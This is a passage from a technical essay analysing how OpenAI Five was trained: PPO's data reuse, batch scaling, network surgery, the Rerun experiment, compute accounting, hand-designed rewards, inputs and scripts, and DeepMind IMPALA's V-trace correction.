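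This result suggests that OpenAI Five did not use PPO as its inventors intended. The main advantage claimed for PPO was that it could learn from each batch several times, and the PPO agents of Engstrom and colleagues made ten passes over each batch. OpenAI Five was designed to use each sample about once, as ordinary actor-critic methods do. When the policy has barely changed since the agent collected the data, r is close to 1 and PPO's update is nearly the same as an ordinary actor-critic update. Clipping still gave some protection against data that was a version or so old, but OpenAI Five probably behaved more like an older actor-critic method than the name PPO suggests.

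Larger batches also sped up training, though less than proportionally. With a batch eight times as large (983,000 decision points instead of 123,000), the agent reached a rating of 175 about 2.5 times sooner. Since it used roughly eight times as many machines, it needed about 3.2 times as much computation to reach the same skill. Berner and colleagues estimated that a two-month run with the large batch would have taken five months or more with the small one.

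The researchers speculated that the benefit of larger batches grows later in training, because it was greater at a rating of 175 than at 100. They also did not tune the learning rate for each batch size, which may have put the larger batches at a disadvantage. The tests do not show whether OpenAI Five needed that much hardware or could eventually have reached the same level with smaller batches and more training time.

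The experiments on staleness and reuse show that adding optimizer chips without adding games would have increased data reuse and slowed learning. Berner and colleagues concluded that good data mattered even more than the amount of compute, at least early in training. To benefit from more compute, the team had to grow the whole system in proportion and keep the data fresh.

### Surgery

OpenAI Five trained for ten months while its task kept changing. Valve released new versions of Dota 2, and the team added items, inputs and actions. Such changes can alter the shape of the network, and the usual response is to start training again. Restarting every two weeks or so would have been impractical. Berner and colleagues estimated that restarting after each of some twenty major changes would have taken 40 months instead of 10, though they said they would have made fewer changes in that case.

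OpenAI developed a set of tools called *surgery* to carry a trained network over to a new design. The main principle is that the new network should at first make exactly the same decisions as the old one, then learn to use its new parts. Surgery extends Net2Net, an earlier method that enlarges a network without changing what it computes.

Consider two layers without constant terms or non-linear steps. Two inputs, 1 and 2, feed a layer with two units, whose outputs feed a single final output. Surgery adds a third unit:

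| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weights, one row per unit | [1, 0], [0.5, 1] | [1, 0], [0.5, 1], [0.3, −0.2] |
| Outputs of the units | 1, 2.5 | 1, 2.5, −0.1 |
| Outgoing weights | [2, −1] | [2, −1, 0] |
| Final output | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The new unit has random incoming weights and an outgoing weight of zero, so it has no effect on the next layer at first. Training can then change that outgoing weight. Suppose the unit outputs −0.1 and a higher final output would have been better. The weight changes in proportion to the unit's output, so it moves slightly below zero. The product of this weight and −0.1 is now positive, which raises the final output a little.

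If the incoming weights had also been zero, the unit would have output zero, and neither set of weights would ever have changed. Random incoming weights also keep new units from being identical and learning the same thing.

The team used the same method to add new inputs, such as timers for when certain creatures and bonuses would next appear. The weights on these inputs started at zero, so the agent played as before until training changed them.

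The team could not follow the rule exactly in its largest surgery. On 26 August 2018, three days after its defeat at The International, the team doubled the size of the network's LSTM, the recurrent part that carries information from one decision to the next. Because an LSTM feeds its output back into itself, new units with random weights disturb the old ones. Setting the new weights to zero would avoid this, but the new units would then all stay identical. The team therefore gave the new weights small random values, as large as possible without a noticeable loss of skill. The network grew from about 44 million parameters to 157 million.

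The team had to introduce new actions gradually. Dota 2 lets a player spend gold to bring a dead hero back immediately, which is called *buyback*. A script controlled this decision at first. When the team handed it to the network all at once, the network used it badly, and the rest of the agent's strategy began to adapt to games full of bad buybacks. The team therefore slowly raised the share of training games that used a new action from none to all. If the agent's rating fell, they went back and raised the share more slowly.

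After each surgery, the optimizer had to run for several hours with a learning rate of zero to rebuild its running averages, and the team had to convert all the old versions of the agent that served as opponents. The team could rarely remove anything from the network, so it set obsolete inputs to constant values.

An abandoned experiment left behind 128 parameters that had the same effect in every situation. Someone later found by accident that setting them to zero made the agent win about 55% of its games against the unaltered version, a small improvement that ten months of training had not produced. The team could not explain why zero was special.

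Some of these changes required a lot of manual work. In *Neural Network Surgery with Sets*, Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019) wrote that people had previously chosen which weights to keep by heuristics and by hand. They developed a way to find the affected parts automatically and tested it on changes to OpenAI Five.

None of this altered PPO's formula. OpenAI needed surgery because it was developing the task and the agent at the same time. PPO, an existing algorithm, could run for ten months on a changing game only because OpenAI had built new tools to keep it going.

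### Rerun

OpenAI tested whether the ten-month training process had been necessary by training a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch, using the final network and the final version of the game throughout. Training began on 18 May 2019 and lasted two months. Rerun used 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of OpenAI Five's total, and won over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five. It was still improving when the team stopped training it.

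So the team did not need surgery to reach that level of skill, and surgery may have held the agent back. Berner and colleagues found that OpenAI Five had levelled off below Rerun's skill level, and they called for research into long-running training without this drawback.

Rerun had some advantage over OpenAI Five because it trained entirely on the version of the game used for the evaluation. OpenAI Five had moved to that major version only on 5 April 2019, less than three weeks before its training ended. Berner and colleagues acknowledged that older agents look weaker when tested on the newest version. This probably doesn't fully explain Rerun's 98% win rate, but they did not measure how much it contributed.

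Rerun also shows that total compute does not determine skill, even with the same learning rule. A better starting setup made more difference than five times the compute. In two months, Rerun, a PPO agent with fixed rules, went from random play to beating OpenAI Five, which had beaten the world champions. Anyone who wants to reproduce OpenAI Five can read this as support for the claim that an existing algorithm and compute are enough. Rerun never played humans, so the evidence for its strength against them is indirect.

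But Berner and colleagues stressed that they could not have run Rerun at the start, because its final setup relied on what they had learned from OpenAI Five. For example, they had made many experimental changes to the training settings during the original run, while Rerun changed only four settings, on a simpler schedule based on that experience. Rerun also overtook OpenAI Five with a horizon of six minutes, although OpenAI Five's had reached 14.

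Some of the original experiments were little better than guesses. In the last days before The International in August 2018, the team repeatedly changed the learning rate, hoping for a sudden improvement. It lost both games and concluded that people choose such settings poorly when they rely on intuition under time pressure. Team members later nicknamed this kind of frantic search "designing skyscrapers".

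Even the final setup needed a change. Rerun's developers found that one item, Divine Rapier, could make the agents get steadily worse during training. A hero who dies drops the Rapier, and an enemy can pick it up. When the agents began to use it, their rewards and ratings fell. The agents kept improving when the team repeated the experiment with the item banned.

OpenAI Five had learned with the Rapier without this problem. The team suspected this was because OpenAI Five received the item only after each hero's reward depended fully on the whole team's performance. A valuable item that changes hands makes individual rewards less predictable, which may have prevented the critic from learning reliable values. This explanation is a guess, but the episode shows that the same learning rule can succeed or fail depending on a detail of the game and when agents encounter it.

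### What the compute figures leave out

To get the figures of 150 and 770 petaflop/s-days, the team counted only the operations of the chips that computed the updates, which accounted for roughly 30% of the cost in dollars. Another 30% went to the graphics chips that chose the actions during play, and 30% to the processors that ran the games. The remaining 10% went to everything else, including the machines that tested the agents. The whole system therefore cost over three times as much as the chips that computed the updates.

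This makes the comparison with AlphaGo Zero uneven, because nearly all of AlphaGo Zero's roughly 1,800 petaflop/s-days went into self-play, which OpenAI Five's figure leaves out. OpenAI Five used about as many graphics chips to choose actions as to compute updates. If the chips choosing actions did as many operations as the others, its total would be about 1,540 petaflop/s-days, and most of the gap between the two systems would disappear. The true figure is probably lower, because choosing an action takes less computation than learning from it.

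The 770 is the total as of the day of the match against OG. By the time OpenAI turned the system off nine days later, the total was 820.

OpenAI Five's compute figure also leaves out failed experiments, as most published figures do. Even the boundary between the final run and earlier work is partly arbitrary. Berner and colleagues gave the example of a team that changes the game after five months of training. Those five months count towards the final figure if the team keeps the old network through surgery, but not if it starts again, although it has used the same amount of compute either way. Berner and colleagues therefore advised readers to take OpenAI Five's figure "with a large grain of salt".

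Rerun's figure does not have this problem, because Rerun trained without surgery. It is the better estimate of what it takes to train such an agent once someone knows the right setup. Even 770 underestimates what it took to find that setup, because it excludes the discarded attempts and the work on the earlier one-on-one bot, for which OpenAI built the first version of Rapid.

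## How much of Dota 2 was built in by hand?

OpenAI's team trained OpenAI Five with PPO, using a reward function, a list of inputs and a menu of actions that they had written specially for Dota 2. Hand-written rules also made some of the decisions in every game. Berner and colleagues describe these parts in their paper's appendices and, for a few, measured the effect of leaving that part out.

### The reward

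A single reward at the end of about 20,000 decisions gives an agent little to learn from, so the team added rewards for events that players generally consider good and penalties for bad ones. The final list has 21 entries. Team members chose what to reward at the start of the project, using their own knowledge of the game, and later made only minor changes.

Some entries pay only the hero who acted, while others pay the full amount to all five heroes. The table gives a few of them, with their value at different times in a game:

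| Event | Who receives it | Listed reward | At 20 minutes | At 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | All five heroes | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Destroying a barracks | All five heroes | 6 | 2.16 | 0.78 |
| Gaining the Aegis | All five heroes | 5 | 1.80 | 0.65 |
| Destroying an outer tower | All five heroes | 2.25 | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| Earning 100 gold | One hero | 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Dying | One hero | −1 | −0.36 | −0.13 |

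OpenAI Five's reward list gives more for destroying a barracks, a building in the enemy's base, than for winning the game. But every reward except the one for winning is multiplied by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, so a barracks is worth less than a win after less than four minutes, long before a team could normally reach one. OpenAI added this factor because heroes grow much stronger during a game and collect rewards faster. Without it, training would concentrate on the late game and neglect the opening.

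Some reward weights exist only to correct others. Killing an enemy hero has a listed reward of −0.6 because a kill also brings gold and experience, which have their own rewards, and the team wanted to reduce the total. The reward for health follows a curve, so a hero who falls from full health to half loses 0.56 and one who falls from half to zero loses 1.44. This builds in the knowledge that health matters most when it is low. The team set the curve once and never tuned it.

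The program then subtracts the other team's average reward from each hero's reward, which makes the game *zero-sum*, meaning that one team's gain is the other's loss. Without this, both teams in self-play could collect a lot of reward by leaving each other alone and gathering gold. The subtraction also rewards defence, because a team that saves its barracks avoids the penalty for losing them.

The last step divides rewards among teammates. OpenAI calls the setting that controls this *team spirit*, written τ. If a hero's own reward is ρ, what it receives is

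(1 − τ) × ρ + τ × (the team's average ρ)

Suppose one hero earns 100 gold early in the game and nobody else earns anything. If we ignore the zero-sum step, that hero's own reward is 0.6 and the team's average is 0.12. At τ = 0.3, the hero receives 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.456, and each teammate receives 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.036. The team's total is still 0.6. At τ = 1, all five would receive 0.12.

OpenAI ultimately wanted the heroes to share rewards fully (τ = 1), since only the team can win. But sharing makes it harder for a hero to learn which of its own actions helped. If the five heroes' rewards fluctuate independently by the same amount, then at τ = 1 a hero's own contribution counts for a fifth as much, while the noise falls only to about 45% of its level without sharing. The hero would need five times as much data to detect the effect of its own action as it would with no sharing. It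 would need only about 2.5% more data at τ = 0.3 and about 11% more at τ = 0.5.

An ablation fits this reasoning. Very early in training, below a TrueSkill rating of 125, agents with no team spirit (τ = 0) learned fastest. At ratings of 150 and 175, agents with τ = 0.5 were ahead. Berner and colleagues expected τ = 1 to be best later on but did not test this. Their main run raised τ from 0.3 to 1, but Rerun overtook that run without raising τ above 0.8.

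### Winning as the only reward

Hand-made rewards can steer an agent away from its real goal. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one kind of shaping never changes which policy is best. It gives each state a score, called its *potential*, and rewards the agent for changes in that score. Ignoring discounting, a bonus of 0.5 for moving from A to B in the corridor must come with a penalty of 0.5 for moving back, so the agent cannot earn points by pacing up and down. Berner and colleagues based their reward loosely on this idea but acknowledged that the guarantee does not apply to it. One reason is that a hero who loses gold keeps the reward for earning it.

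There is some evidence that OpenAI's shaped reward did not always track winning. Setting the 128 leftover parameters to zero made the agent win more often but left its shaped reward about the same, and Berner and colleagues think this is why training had never found the improvement. The reward code also had bugs. In June 2018, OpenAI reported that it had recently fixed one that gave agents a large penalty for reaching level 25, then the highest level. The version with this and other bugs had already beaten amateur teams.

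To find out how much the shaping helped, the team trained a small-scale agent whose only reward came from winning or losing. They also had to lengthen its horizon from three minutes to an hour, because a win 20 minutes away would count for about 0.1% of its value with the three-minute horizon, compared with about 72% with the one-hour horizon. The comparison therefore changed two things at once.

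The agent reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, which surprised the team. That is well above the hand-written bot's rating of about 105, but far below the 254 of the OpenAI Five version that beat OG. The agent also needed far more experience than the one with shaped rewards to reach the same skill level.

Its play was weaker at the start of games, but it had learned to coordinate fights closer to the end. We would expect this if the critic, like AlphaGo Zero's network, can learn to judge late situations before early ones.

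PPO learned a long team game well enough to beat the hand-written bot consistently, with no reward for gold, kills or buildings, which is good evidence for OpenAI's claim about existing algorithms. But the run does not show that PPO could have reached the level of the champions this way, and Berner and colleagues call the extra rewards important for successful training. The earlier test with the one-on-one bot is less encouraging. Its rating, on a separate scale for that game, stalled at about 70, the level of semi-professionals, while the best version reached 90. The five-player agent also kept its other advantages, including the designed inputs and the scripted shopping.

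### What the agent could see and do

For each decision, OpenAI Five receives about 16,000 values from the game's programming interface. More than half of them describe individual units. The input has room for 189 units, including heroes, buildings and *creeps* (the small soldiers that march towards the enemy base). Each unit has 43 basic numbers, such as position, speed, attack damage and recent hit points, and heroes have many more. If an enemy hero disappears from view, the input repeats what the team last saw of it.

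The game does not directly show some of these values, such as whether an enemy is attacking the hero or which abilities that enemy has unlocked, so the team wrote code to estimate them from what it does show. Other inputs, such as the time until a projectile arrives or a grid of the nearby ground that a hero can walk on, save the network some calculation.

Berner and colleagues say they took care to give the agent only information that a human player could find. In August 2018, they removed some observations that they describe as "cheating" in their change log. The agent still sees all the information at once, about 7.5 times a second, while a person has to click on units and menus to find much of it.

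The interface sometimes hurt the agent too. Until shortly before June 2018, the agent's input left out the zones where one hero's shrapnel falls, although people can see them on the screen. The agent learned to walk out of these zones when its health fell, but not to avoid entering them. In a Reddit discussion that gwern archived, an OpenAI developer said that the team at first didn't tell the agent about all the trees on the map, and that this was one reason they left out tangoes, a healing item that heroes use on trees.

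The team also designed the network around this interface. It processes abilities and items with the same weights whichever hero they belong to, so it doesn't have to learn what a spell does separately for each hero. Convolution shares weights for the same reason in Go. The final version also pooled a quarter of the processed input across the five copies of the network. The heroes' inputs were nearly identical anyway, but the pooling gave the copies a narrow direct link. In June 2018, OpenAI had described the system as having no such link.

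The network first picks a primary action, such as moving, attacking or casting a particular spell, and then fills in up to three details: a delay of 0 to 3 frames, one of 189 units as a target, and one of 81 points on a grid. With at most 30 primary actions, there are 30 × 4 × 189 × 81 = 1,837,080 combinations. Because the network chooses each part separately, it needs only about 30 + 4 + 189 + 81 = 304 outputs.

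Simple hand-written filters removed primary actions that made no sense at the moment, such as a spell that was still recharging or an attack with no target nearby. In the games against OG, they left an average of 8.1 primary actions. The agent therefore didn't have to learn by trial and error that the removed actions fail. It could still choose some invalid combinations, such as a spell aimed at the wrong kind of unit, and these did nothing.

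The team had to adjust this design when learning went wrong. When the agent first learned to place *wards*, items that reveal part of the map, it used one output to choose both where to walk and where to put a ward. It often dropped wards in the direction it was already walking. OpenAI (2018) suspected that the shared output was mostly learning about movement, and used surgery to split it in two. The team also gave teleporting its own target output, because teleports are so rare that the signal from other actions would have overwhelmed theirs. PPO adjusted the weights in both cases, but people had to notice the problem and decide where the network needed another output.

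The interface also determined the agent's reaction time. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) repeated Brockman's estimate of about 80 milliseconds and said this was faster than the human players. Before its August 2018 match, OpenAI raised the reaction time to 200 milliseconds and reported no evidence that this changed the agent's play. The final version averaged 217 milliseconds, compared with a typical human visual reaction time of about 250. Fast reactions may have helped in some fights, but they probably don't explain the win over OG.

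### Decisions left to scripts

In the version that beat OG, scripts still made four kinds of decision:

- **Abilities:** each hero improved its spells in a fixed order.
- **Items:** each hero bought its equipment in a fixed order, and simple rules kept it supplied with consumable items such as healing.
- **Item swaps:** a rule kept roughly the most valuable items ready for use and put the rest in the hero's backpack.
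- **The courier:** a program controlled the unit that carries items from the shop to the heroes.

OpenAI originally wrote the item and ability schedules for its scripted bot. Berner and colleagues thank Michael Cohen, who writes Dota 2 guides, for guides and builds. In the Reddit discussion, a developer said that the team compared win rates to choose between scripted purchases. The choice of items therefore came from human expertise and from trial and error outside PPO.

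The agent influenced the shopping in one respect. By convention, a team's poorest heroes buy the items everybody shares, such as wards. The script followed this convention and used the agent's network to predict which heroes would end up poorest.

Item purchases are also the one place where OpenAI Five used data from human games. To prepare the agent for opponents with different equipment, the team randomly deleted items from its shopping lists during training and inserted others that people usually buy for that hero. OpenAI said in June 2018 that the system used no human data. That is right in the usual sense, because the agent never learned by imitating human players, but human statistics did influence which situations it trained in.

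Berner and colleagues explain that the scripts remained mostly for historical reasons. They began with a small set of learned actions and gradually added more. Each addition took engineering work, and the agent sometimes quickly learned never to use a new action before it could discover when the action was useful. They believe the agent would eventually have played better without the scripts, but they saw no need to remove them once it was superhuman.

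The developers tried to replace the scripted rule for item swaps. They said in the Reddit discussion that the agent learned to swap items reasonably well, but no better than the script. In the weeks before the match against OG, training became unstable, and the team suspected that new actions might be to blame. They returned to an earlier version of the network, which still used the scripted rule.

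The claim that the agent would have improved without scripts is plausible but unproven. A learned policy could adapt its purchases to the opponent, which a fixed schedule cannot do. But the problems with new actions suggest that letting the agent learn the remaining decisions would have taken more than extra compute.

Even the rules for the courier affected how the agent played. Until August 2018, each hero had its own courier that enemies couldn't kill, instead of one vulnerable courier for the whole team. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) explains that the extra couriers constantly brought healing items, so the heroes could keep attacking when they would normally have had to retreat. This produced the agent's characteristic high-pressure style. OpenAI switched to a single courier less than a week before the agent lost both its games at The International, but did not think the switch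 caused the losses.

### Randomized training games

The first Dota agent to beat OpenAI's bots, in March 2017, got confused when it played people. The team then randomly varied the heroes' health, speed, starting level and other properties in training, and the agent began to beat humans. OpenAI Five also used this method, with heroes starting each training game with slightly different amounts of gold, experience, armour and other properties.

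Other randomizations dealt with specific problems, such as the agents' avoidance of Roshan, a powerful monster that drops the Aegis when killed. Early in training, the agents always lost to Roshan and learned to stay away, and they kept avoiding it even when they were strong enough to win. OpenAI therefore set Roshan's health at random between zero and its full value. Roshan was very weak in some training games, so the agents could discover that killing it was worthwhile. The reward of 5 for the Aegis also encouraged them to kill it.

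A third problem was that all five heroes tended to stay together in one *lane*, one of the three paths between the bases. This helped in the short term but left the resources in the other lanes to the opponent. The team therefore assigned each hero to random lanes at the start of a training game and penalized it for leaving them. Ten seconds in the wrong lane reduced the hero's reward by up to 1.5, more than dying did.

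In June 2018, OpenAI listed these lane assignments among the features that helped the agent explore. Berner and colleagues later trained an agent without them. It learned about as well, and they concluded that the assignments may have been unnecessary. The test covered early training, so it could have missed a benefit that appears only at high skill. Still, a feature the designers considered useful may have done little, and the same could be true of others they never tested.

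### Seventeen heroes and a calculated draft

In June 2018, OpenAI Five played only games in which both teams had the same five heroes. By August, it could play 18 heroes. OpenAI later removed Lich because a game update had changed his abilities. The developers said on Reddit that they had first picked the heroes they expected to be easiest to learn, such as those with ranged attacks and simple abilities, and later added others for balance. The final version of the game also excluded items and bonuses that let a player control several units at once.

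*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning (2024)* describes OpenAI Five's victory as a win in "a simplified version of Dota 2". A player in the Reddit discussion was more critical, calculating that 17 heroes can form 6,188 teams of five, or 0.0037% of the 168 million possible in the full game. The agent had trained many times with each of these teams, while human players often have to work out an unfamiliar combination during a game.

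The percentage makes the task look somewhat harder than it is, because an agent doesn't need to practise every combination if its skill with a hero carries over between teams. Another commenter argued that the agent could clearly learn the rest of the heroes with enough time.

OpenAI tested a larger hero pool with small training runs. With 80 heroes, the agent reached a given skill at about 0.8 times the speed it had with 17, so it needed about 25% more training. Berner and colleagues concluded that an agent with Rerun's resources could probably learn the larger pool with only about 20% more training. But they measured skill only in games with five heroes, so the test doesn't show how well the agent played the other 75, only that learning 80 heroes barely slowed progress with those five. When OpenAI tried to bring new heroes up to professional level before the OG match, those heroes fell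 behind the original ones.

Tencent later trained an agent to play *Honor of Kings*, a similar mobile game, with a pool of 40 heroes. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning (2020)* reports that the agent beat top human players. Its developers used several new and existing techniques to handle the large pool. They first trained separate agents on fixed line-ups, using human data to balance the teams, then trained one network to imitate all these agents, and finally let it practise with random line-ups.

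This is evidence that a larger pool is learnable, though probably not by running the same training for longer. It is weak evidence about Dota 2 because the team did not report a comparison with OpenAI's exact method. The games also differ: *Honor of Kings* has a smaller map, fewer skills per hero and shorter games, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games (2025)*.

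The small pool also made OpenAI's drafting method possible. The team had added an extra output to the network to show the agent's predicted chance of winning. At the start of a game, this prediction depends mainly on the heroes, so it can be used to estimate a line-up's strength. For the August 2018 match, the team spent a week generating an artificial opening frame for each of the 11 million possible line-ups from a pool of 18 heroes and writing a program to search them.

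The program uses *minimax*, picking the hero that gives the best result if the opponent replies as well as possible. Suppose hero X leads to a 60% chance of winning after one reply and 45% after another, while hero Y leads to 52% and 50%. Minimax picks Y, even though X has the higher average, because the worst case for Y is 50%, compared with 45% for X. In the first game against OG, the program rated the humans' first pick as a mistake and raised its estimate of OpenAI Five's chance of winning from 52.8% to 65.1%.

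These numbers come from games that the agent played against itself, so they may not hold against human opponents. But the draft clearly mattered in the August 2018 games. OpenAI Five chose its own heroes for the first two games and won both, with predicted chances of winning of 95% and 76.2%. For the third game, the audience deliberately gave it a poor line-up. Its predicted chance of winning fell to 2.9%, and it lost.

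The agent later depended less on this advantage. Between October 2018 and January 2019, it beat the professional teams Lithium and SG Esports with line-ups a third party had chosen for The International, and beat SG Esports twice when both sides had the same heroes. Both games against the champions, OG, used the drafting program, so they don't provide an equivalent test.

With 40 heroes, there are about 214 billion line-ups, nearly 44,000 times as many as with 17, so Tencent's researchers built a learned alternative to the drafting method that Irpan (2019), a machine-learning researcher, called a "quick hack". Their system, described in *Which Heroes to Pick?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), combined neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search and also planned for a series of games in which a team may use each hero only once. Drafting from a large pool can therefore be solved, but Tencent's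 solution added a search that is not part of PPO.

### Did these choices make the problem easier?

Berner and colleagues defend their interface by saying that they wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and that rendering every training game would have multiplied the project's cost. In June 2018, OpenAI was training on 256 graphics chips and estimated that rendering alone would take thousands.

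Both reasons are good ones, and trouble seeing the screen wasn't why OG's players lost. But the argument about saving compute counts against the view that only compute mattered, because OpenAI had an enormous amount of it and still chose an interface that needed less.

The defence also works less well for the scripts and the draft, which are part of Dota's strategy. A hero's equipment affects what it can do for the rest of the game, and the draft affects the game before it begins. By scripting these decisions, OpenAI removed some of the longest-term ones from a project meant to test long-term planning. The agent still had to plan its fights, movements and attacks on buildings, and it improved when its horizon grew to several minutes, so the result on long games is real for the decisions left to the agent.

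The scripts were also a handicap in the match, because OG's players could change their purchases in response to the game and OpenAI Five could not. A fixed schedule makes learning easier but limits how good the agent can become, so beating the champions with one is, if anything, more impressive. The restrictions on heroes applied to both teams but favored OpenAI Five, which had specialized in those 17 heroes, while OG's players were used to the whole game.

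DeepMind's AlphaStar also used human knowledge for such decisions. It learned its StarCraft build orders, the counterpart of item purchases, with help from statistics taken from human games, whereas OpenAI wrote the knowledge into a script.

Berner and colleagues tested only some of their design choices. They report no ablations of the zero-sum step, the shrinking of rewards over time, Roshan's random health, the action filters or the scripted purchases. They say some inputs left over from the one-on-one bot are probably obsolete, and the small differences between the five heroes' inputs may be unnecessary, but they tested neither. So we don't know how much of the agent's skill depended on these details, or whether PPO would have learned the game without them given more compute.

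Berner and colleagues conclude by suggesting that their methods could solve any two-team, zero-sum game that a computer can simulate hundreds of thousands of times in parallel. This may well be true of PPO, Rapid and surgery, but a team applying them to a new game would have to choose new rewards, inputs, actions and randomizations.

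## Was IMPALA's V-trace a new algorithm or a repair?

OpenAI wrote OpenAI Five's rewards, inputs and scripts for a single game. DeepMind wanted IMPALA to learn many tasks with one setup, so its designers built in much less about each task. In every DMLab-30 task, the agent sees a 96 × 72 pixel image (plus text in the language tasks) and picks from the same nine actions, such as moving forward or looking left. It isn't told which task it is playing. The designers instead changed the learning rule, because IMPALA gets its speed by having the network learn from games played by slightly older versions of itself.

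### How the actors fall behind

The main alternative to IMPALA, A3C, runs many workers in parallel. Each worker plays its own copy of the game, calculates an update to the network's parameters, and sends it to a central copy of the network. A related method, batched A2C, moves many copies of the game forward together so that a graphics chip can choose all their actions at once, but each step then takes as long as the slowest copy. In tests by Espeholt and colleagues on one machine with a graphics chip, batched A2C processed 13,000 frames a second on a simple fruit-collecting task, but only 5,500 on a puzzle task with slow restarts and episodes of varying length.

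IMPALA's actors don't wait for each other. An actor copies the latest parameters from the learner, makes 100 decisions, puts a record of them in a queue and starts again. The learner takes batches of these records and updates the network. It also saves time because it receives whole sequences and can process all their images in parallel. On the same two tasks and similar hardware, IMPALA processed 21,000 and 24,000 frames a second.

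The drawback is policy lag. Suppose an actor copies version 50 of the network. While it plays and its record waits in the queue, the learner may complete five updates using other actors' games. The learner then trains version 55 on a game played by version 50, though version 55 might rarely choose some of the recorded actions.

A 2016 system called GA3C had already separated the actors from the learner in a similar way, but its training was unstable. Its developers added a small constant to the action probabilities, which only partly solved the problem, according to Espeholt and colleagues.

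### The V-trace target

*Importance sampling* is the simplest way to learn about one policy from data that another policy collected. It weights each action by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. Suppose the old policy in the corridor stepped right half the time and the new one steps right 80% of the time. A right step in the old data counts 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 times, and a left step 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 times. PPO's ratio r is the same quantity. IMPALA's learner can calculate it because the actors send their action probabilities along with the game data.

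V-trace uses these ratios to correct the *target*, the number towards which the critic moves its estimate of a state's value. For the state at step s, the target is

v_s = V(x_s) + Σ γ^(t−s) × (c_s × … × c_(t−1)) × ρ_t × δ_t

The sum runs over n steps starting at t = s, where the product of c's is 1. δ_t is the critic's prediction error, calculated as in GAE. ρ_t and c_t are both the probability ratio for the action at step t, capped at ρ̄ and c̄ respectively. IMPALA set both caps to 1.

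Take a game with two decisions and no discounting. The critic values the first state at 1, the second at 2 and the end at 0. The rewards are 0 and 3, and the ratios are 0.5 and 2, so the new policy is half as likely as the old one to take the first action and twice as likely to take the second:

| | First decision | Second decision |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error δ | 0 + 2 − 1 = 1 | 3 + 0 − 2 = 1 |
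| Probability ratio | 0.5 | 2 |
| ρ, with a ceiling of 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total weight on the error | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |

The target for the first state is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. Without correction it would be 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, the total reward in the recorded game. V-trace reduces that game's influence because the new policy is less likely to make the first move. Importance sampling without ceilings would give 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5.

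V-trace also corrects the policy update. The learner calculates each action's advantage from the corrected target for the next state, then multiplies that advantage by ρ. Here the target is 2 + 1 = 3, so the first action's weighted advantage is 0.5 × (0 + 3 − 1) = 1, instead of 2 without the correction.

If there is no lag, every ratio is 1 and the critic's intermediate estimates cancel out. The target is then the sum of the next n rewards plus the critic's estimate of the state after them, which is the ordinary n-step target that actor-critic methods already used. V-trace therefore includes the older rule as a special case and differs from it only as far as the policies differ, as one would expect from a repair.

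### What the two ceilings do

The ceiling on ρ determines which policy's value the critic learns. With a ceiling of 1, the right step in the corridor counts 1 time instead of 1.6, while the left step still counts 0.4 times. The old policy takes both steps equally often, so the critic ends up learning the value of a policy that steps right 1 / (1 + 0.4) = 71% of the time. If the policy changed in the same way in all three squares, the values are:

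| | Chance of stepping right | Value of square B |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 50% | 0.524 |
| Policy that V-trace evaluates | 71% | 0.750 |
| New policy | 80% | 0.809 |

V-trace removes most but not all of the error. In this example, a ceiling of 1.6 or more would give exactly the new policy's value, and a ceiling close to zero would give the old policy's value.

The ceiling on c doesn't affect the value the critic eventually learns. Once the critic has settled on 0.750 for square B, steps to the right from there produce an error of +0.066 with a weight of 1, and steps to the left produce an error of −0.166 with a weight of 0.4. The weighted errors average zero, and multiplying them by factors from earlier steps doesn't change that.

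The weight c determines how fast the critic learns, by controlling how much of a later error reaches earlier states in a single update. It needs a ceiling because the c's from successive decisions are multiplied together. If the ratio were 1.1 for 99 decisions in a row, the product would be over 12,000, and that one game would swamp the others in the batch. With a ceiling of 1, the product can never grow. The ρ's are never multiplied together, so their noise doesn't grow with the length of the game.

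In theory, a higher ceiling on ρ makes the critic more accurate but noisier. The team tried 1, 10 and 100 and got the best results with 1, which makes the value slightly wrong but less noisy. The proof that V-trace converges assumes a separate table entry for each state, so evidence that it works with neural networks has to come from experiments.

### Where V-trace came from

Researchers had used importance sampling in RL since at least 2000. Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2016), in *Safe and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, compared it with two other ways of learning from another policy's data and proposed a fourth, Retrace. All four multiply later prediction errors by a factor for each step in between:

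| Method | Factor per step | Noise | Guaranteed to converge | Uses long sequences fully when policies are similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | ratio | High | For any two policies | Yes |
| Q^π(λ) | λ | Low | Only for similar policies | Yes |
| Tree-backup | λ × new policy's probability | Low | For any two policies | No |
| Retrace | λ × the smaller of 1 and the ratio | Low | For any two policies | Yes |

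λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Tree-backup's drawback is easy to see in the corridor. With the coin-flipping policy and λ = 1, its factor is 0.5 at every step, so an error ten steps later counts for about 0.1%, even if the old and new policies are identical. Retrace's factor would be 1 throughout.

V-trace's c has the same form as Retrace's factor, and Rémi Munos, the first author of the Retrace paper, was also on the IMPALA team. The main difference is that Retrace learns a value for every action in every state, while V-trace is built for critics like A3C's, which learn only one value per state. Retrace's prediction error already averages over the new policy's next choices, so it needs no weight of its own, and Retrace can learn the new policy's exact values. V-trace has to weight its prediction error by ρ, and the ceiling on ρ introduces the small error seen in the corridor.

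*The Reactor* (2017) also describes an actor-critic agent that used Retrace before IMPALA, and DeepMind later compared IMPALA with it on Atari. V-trace was therefore a new formula built from known parts, and DeepMind already had a similar formula in Retrace. A team in 2017 could not have taken V-trace from a library, but the step from Retrace to V-trace was smaller than the step from AlphaGo's policy gradient to AlphaGo Zero's search-guided loop.

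### How much correction did IMPALA need?

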